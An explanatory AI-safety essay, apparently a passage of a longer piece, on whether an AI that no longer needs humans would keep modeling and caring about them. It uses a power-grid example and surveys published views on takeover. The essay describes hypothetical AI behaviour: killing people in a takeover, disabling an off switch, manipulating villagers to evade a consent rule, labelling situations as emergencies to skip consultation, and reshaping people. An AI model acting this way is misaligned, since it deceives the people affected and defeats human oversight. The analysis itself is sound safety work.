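The loss could be much larger if the AI followed rules or instructions, which it can do without caring about people. It could keep every home above 18 degrees using only thermometers, even after it had forgotten why people need heat. But to follow a rule never to cut off anyone who would suffer badly from the cold, it needs a model of people that can identify, for example, an old woman who lives alone and won't ask for help. If that model lapsed, the AI could leave her without heat while still obeying the rule as far as it could tell. Similarly, a language model that does what people mean would, without a good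 idea of what they mean, start following their words literally, even when the result wasn't what they wanted.

Losing the model would also make a lack of concern harder to repair. If engineers later found a way to raise *w* above zero, they would have to teach the AI what hurts people before it could act on its new concern. An AI that still understood people could act on it right away.

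## Would an AI that cares about humans keep modeling them?

An AI that cared enough about people's welfare would have a reason to keep modeling them after it stopped needing them. How much is enough depends on what the AI would have to give up to treat them well.

Suppose robots do every job on the power grid, and the AI wants to build a new line. Plan A takes the direct route past a village cemetery and is worth 100 points to the grid. Plan B goes around a hill and is worth 60. The AI thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the villagers oppose plan A. If they do, plan A would lower their welfare by 80 units. If they don't, it wouldn't lower their welfare at all. Plan B wouldn't lower their welfare in either case.

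As in the example of the January power cut, the AI scores each plan by its value to the grid minus the harm to people, which here is a weight *c* times the welfare they lose. If *c* is zero, nothing about the villagers can change the AI's choice, as with the strike once the robots were good enough. But the same is true for every *c* up to 0.5, because plan A would score at least 60 even if the AI knew the villagers opposed it.

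| Value of plan B to the grid | *c* | Best plan without knowing the villagers' view | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
| 60 | 0.75 | A | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | A or B | 20 |
| 99 | 0.0125 | A | 0 |
| 99 | 0.02 | A | 0.3 |
| 99 | 0.025 | A or B | 0.5 |

An AI with a *c* of 0.4 cares about the villagers enough to give up as much as 32 points to spare them the line. But plan B would require giving up 40, so the AI has no reason to find out what they think.

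If plan B is worth 99, the threshold falls to 0.0125, and even a slight concern gives the AI a reason to ask. But the answer is then worth at most half a point, so the AI will ask only if asking takes very little effort. If both plans were worth 100, an AI with any concern would choose plan B without asking, sparing the villagers the line but learning nothing about them.

That last case assumes the AI already knows plan B is harmless. The route around the hill might cross a pasture that matters more to the village than the cemetery does, and an AI that had stopped learning about people wouldn't know.

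### Would a little concern be enough?

AI researchers disagree about whether an AI that took over the world would care about people slightly, and whether that would help them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks slight concern is quite plausible. He points out that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of creatures too weak to demand it. AI systems learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for being kind to people. Christiano also sees almost no selection pressure against a tiny amount of kindness, because it costs so little. (He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.)

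In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If plan B gave up only a billionth of plan A's value, a *c* of about a billionth would be enough to make the villagers' view matter. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and roughly a 70 percent chance that it would have such a motivation and that the motivation would be strong enough.

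Yudkowsky starts from a similar figure and draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 from his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. In the formula, it makes no difference how little the AI gives up under plan B if *c* is zero. Yudkowsky agreed in a follow-up Q&A with the podcast *Bankless* that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them, so he and Greenblatt disagree mainly about whether it would care even that much.

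They may also mean different things by caring a little. In the formula, *c* is a fixed weight, so if everything at stake for the grid became a billion times more valuable while the villagers stayed the same, protecting them would take a *c* a billion times larger. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is a vast amount of matter, and a small fixed weight on people might not outweigh it. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would spend a small *share* of its resources on people however rich it became. Some people give to charity that way, but nobody knows which form an AI's concern would take.

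Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that most forms of slight concern wouldn't do people much good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement to their book, they say a small preference for human welfare would get mixed up with the AI's other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might also change them. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI would keep humans only if it preferred having them around to whatever it could make from their atoms.

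Christiano replies that ordinary kindness corrects itself, because someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will try something else. Soares worries that creatures with inconsistent preferences might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved him somewhat toward expecting that an AI would keep people alive and change them rather than kill them.

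Christiano's kind of correction works only if the AI notices that people object. Noticing objections is harder than keeping people alive, and an AI that cared only slightly could easily skip it. Greenblatt notes that preserving Earth would take more resources than moving people into shelters, and that scanning their brains and running them as software would take the least. An AI that cared only slightly would tend to choose whichever option used the fewest resources among those it thought people would accept. To choose well, it would have to know that many people regard being scanned and discarded as death. Christiano and Greenblatt seem to have the better argument that a little concern could keep people alive, but Yudkowsky and Soares are right that treating people well requires much more.

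### Caring about people or about a picture of them

Some concern for others depends on getting something in return. A shopkeeper might ask after a regular customer's sick mother and forget about her once the customer moves away. Clark, Mills and Powell (1986) found that people who wanted an exchange relationship, in which each favor earns another, kept better track of someone's needs when that person would have a chance to return the favor. That chance made no difference to people who wanted a communal relationship, in which each person helps because the other needs it.

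An AI might care about its human crews only while they are useful, and stop when the robots arrive. This might be hard to tell in advance, because lasting concern would lead to the same behavior as long as the crews had something to offer.

In a second experiment, people who wanted a communal relationship kept better track of the other person's needs even when they could do nothing to help. Decision theory, which gives no value to information that can't change a choice, can't easily explain this. People who care about someone apparently want to know how that person is doing anyway. An AI whose concern for people was just a number in a formula would have no such interest, so it might stop paying attention sooner than a person who cared equally.

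Caring about someone also makes people more likely to take that person's perspective. In *An additional antecedent of empathic concern*, Batson, Eklund and colleagues (2007) led participants to value the welfare of a person in need. The participants then took the person's perspective more, which partly explained why they felt more concern and helped more. So, at least in humans, concern for someone can create a desire to know more about them, even though such knowledge may not create concern.

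But an AI could care deeply about people and have no interest in learning more about them. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people come to resent them. It cares about a fixed picture of people. If the villagers stopped burying their dead and wanted the cemetery for a school, this AI would keep protecting the graves. An AI that cared about people as they are would take failed predictions as a sign that its model was out of date, but this one might conclude that something had gone wrong with the people. If it were powerful enough, it could change them back, and then it would never need to update its model.

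Even an AI that cares about people as they are will stop asking once it is sure of the answer. If *c* is 1 and plan B is worth 60, knowing the villagers' view is worth 20 points when the AI puts the chance that they oppose the line at 0.5, 0.4 points when it puts that chance at 0.01, and nothing when it is certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) similarly argues that a robot serving a person who can switch it off has a reason to accept correction because it is uncertain about what it should aim for. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

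Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to learn about people, but they may not like how it does so. The 2016 paper warns that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. The grid AI might similarly study the villagers' messages and brain scans instead of asking them, which would keep its model of them excellent and up to date but give them no say in its decisions.

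### If humans worked for ants

People's descriptions of their own wishes may also be too limited to guide a much more capable AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer explores this through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. Conitzer has the humans do what the ants would want *by the ants' own concepts*, because people usually hope to align AI with human wishes in the same way. He assumes that the ants have managed this and asks whether they would be happy with the result.

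In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. Then a disease kills whole colonies, and the humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything the ants didn't already care about. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, but their motive is the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to spear them. The ants can't understand what an anteater farm is, so they can't object to one.

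In later memoirs, the humans may take only actions that an ant could recognize. They work out that a fungus is killing the ants and lead infected ants away from their colonies. But they aren't allowed to use an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse anyway.

The last two memoirs are the most relevant to modeling. In one, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that nobody may change. Humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from meteorites and the aging Sun, while the ants stay on Earth in the same kind of hill. The humans know a lot about threats to ants, but they don't need to wonder whether the ants might like to live somewhere else. They are protecting a fixed picture of the ants, and they devote far more resources to it than the villagers' cemetery would get.

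In the final memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It has concluded that some ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now uses rival theories to interpret their behavior. It keeps modeling the ants because it cares about them, but Conitzer doubts that its questions have answers, since an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. If the Council settled on giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, that decision would reflect the Council's views more than the ants'.

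An AI in the Council's position might keep modeling people as long as it expected to learn something. It might also decide that studying them further would settle nothing and turn to philosophy instead.

The comparison is least convincing where it relies on ants being unable to talk. People can ask questions, learn new concepts and complain about an anteater farm once someone shows them one. Conitzer acknowledges that the gap between AI and people might be smaller, so that people could still usefully weigh in on decisions with a lot of effort and help. In that case, a good AI would spend much of its effort explaining the options, and it would need to model what people fail to understand as well as what they currently want.

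### Could neglect weaken concern?

An AI that stopped paying attention to people could treat them worse without caring about them any less. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that the AI loses 5 points by finding out what the villagers think. It asks them as long as it believes the chance that they oppose the line is 0.5. But if nobody has complained for years, it may lower its estimate to 0.1. Knowing their view is then worth only 4 points, so it builds the line without asking. If the real chance is still 0.5, the AI does worse by its own standards, and it may never discover this because it has stopped asking.

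People's silence is poor evidence that they are content, especially if they have given up on being heard. Once robots do the work, people's discontent doesn't affect the quality of repairs either.

An AI with a small concern for humans could also neglect it amid everything else it was doing. Greenblatt says that people and organizations almost never meet extremely small priorities well when these are unlike their other work, even when doing so would take very little effort. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive and never get around to it. But keeping people alive is one large, obvious task, and an AI could much more easily fail to get around to millions of small ones, such as noticing that a village has changed its mind about a cemetery.

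In people, neglecting someone may weaken concern for them. McAuliffe and colleagues found that people who try to stay detached from someone in distress report feeling less concern. The way people think about someone can also affect how they act. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* describes an experiment in which participants divided a desirable task and a dull one between themselves and another person. Imagining the other person's feelings made them more likely to act morally, while imagining themselves in that person's situation did not. Together with Batson and colleagues' result, this suggests that attention and concern can reinforce each other, so losing one could weaken the other. But these experiments lasted only minutes, so they don't show what years of neglect would do.

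An AI with a fixed *c* wouldn't have this problem. But a trained AI would store its concern in the same weights as everything else it had learned, and further training on robots could change those weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether its concern would fade faster or slower than its knowledge of people.

### Rules that hold attention in place

A rule can make an AI pay attention to people even when its concern for them is too weak to do so. Suppose a rule forbids the AI to build a line that the villagers oppose. If it doesn't know their view, it has to use plan B and gets 60. If it finds out, it can use plan A whenever they don't object, for an average of 80. Learning their view is therefore worth 20 points to the AI, even if c is zero.

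A rule that only required the AI to ask the villagers would be much weaker, because an AI with a *c* of 0.4 would hold a meeting, learn that they hated the line and still build it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI safety should depend mainly on motivations like these, which concern the action itself instead of its long-term results. An honest person, for example, won't tell one lie now to prevent five later. Carlsmith thinks an AI should treat following instructions the same way. Such an AI would have to keep modeling whoever gave the instructions in order to understand what they meant, even if it didn't need them for anything else. But if only the grid company gave it instructions, it might understand the managers very well and the villagers hardly at all.

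This approach may not require an AI to have exactly the right concept of honesty or consent. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs in some unusual cases. If the AI uses this concept to filter out bad actions, it can still reject the dangerous ones, much as an image classifier can recognize most cats without seeing them as people do. Trying to produce the most catlike image possible would magnify any error in the classifier's concept of a cat. So an AI that checks whether villagers agree to a line could have a slightly odd idea of agreement and still treat them decently, but one that reshapes the world to make people as happy as possible would need a much more accurate idea of happiness.

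Carlsmith considers two problems with such rules especially serious. One is that an AI may look for the nearest plan that a rule doesn't forbid. If the villagers were opposed and *c* were zero, the grid AI would gain 40 points by turning their no into a yes. It might describe the line misleadingly, ask only the families who had no one buried there, or wait until the opponents had moved away. The rule would give it a strong reason to model the villagers accurately and to use the model against them. A further rule against manipulation would help, but the AI might find a way around that too.

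The other problem is how much weight to give a rule. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it whenever enough is at stake, but one that gives it too much may become obsessed with avoiding any chance of a violation. A grid AI that had to avoid acting against anyone's wishes might poll the whole district during a storm before switching any line back on. Carlsmith therefore favors strong but finite weights. The AI might then be able to skip consultation in an emergency, which would give it a reason to classify more situations as emergencies.

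A habit of consulting people might be sturdier than a rule if it were part of how the AI saw itself. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that people follow norms largely because they want to think well of themselves, while AI developers mostly train for results. An AI trained for results might treat a rule as a constraint on its real aims and look for gaps in it. Byrnes similarly argues that human decency relies on social drives that an AI wouldn't have by default. Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because current AI systems behave reasonably well in many situations that their training didn't cover.

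Carlsmith's hope applies mainly to AI systems of intermediate ability, whose opportunities to seize power people can still limit. An AI that did not need people at all would have many more ways around any particular rule. He still calls it extremely scary to rely on powerful AI with alien motives, and wants developers to find an alternative before they build superintelligence.

A rule would also have to carry over to the AI's successors. Carlsmith points out that an AI with a strong aversion to lying might still build another AI that lies. Likewise, a grid AI that never built a line without the villagers' agreement could hand the job to a successor that had never learned about people.
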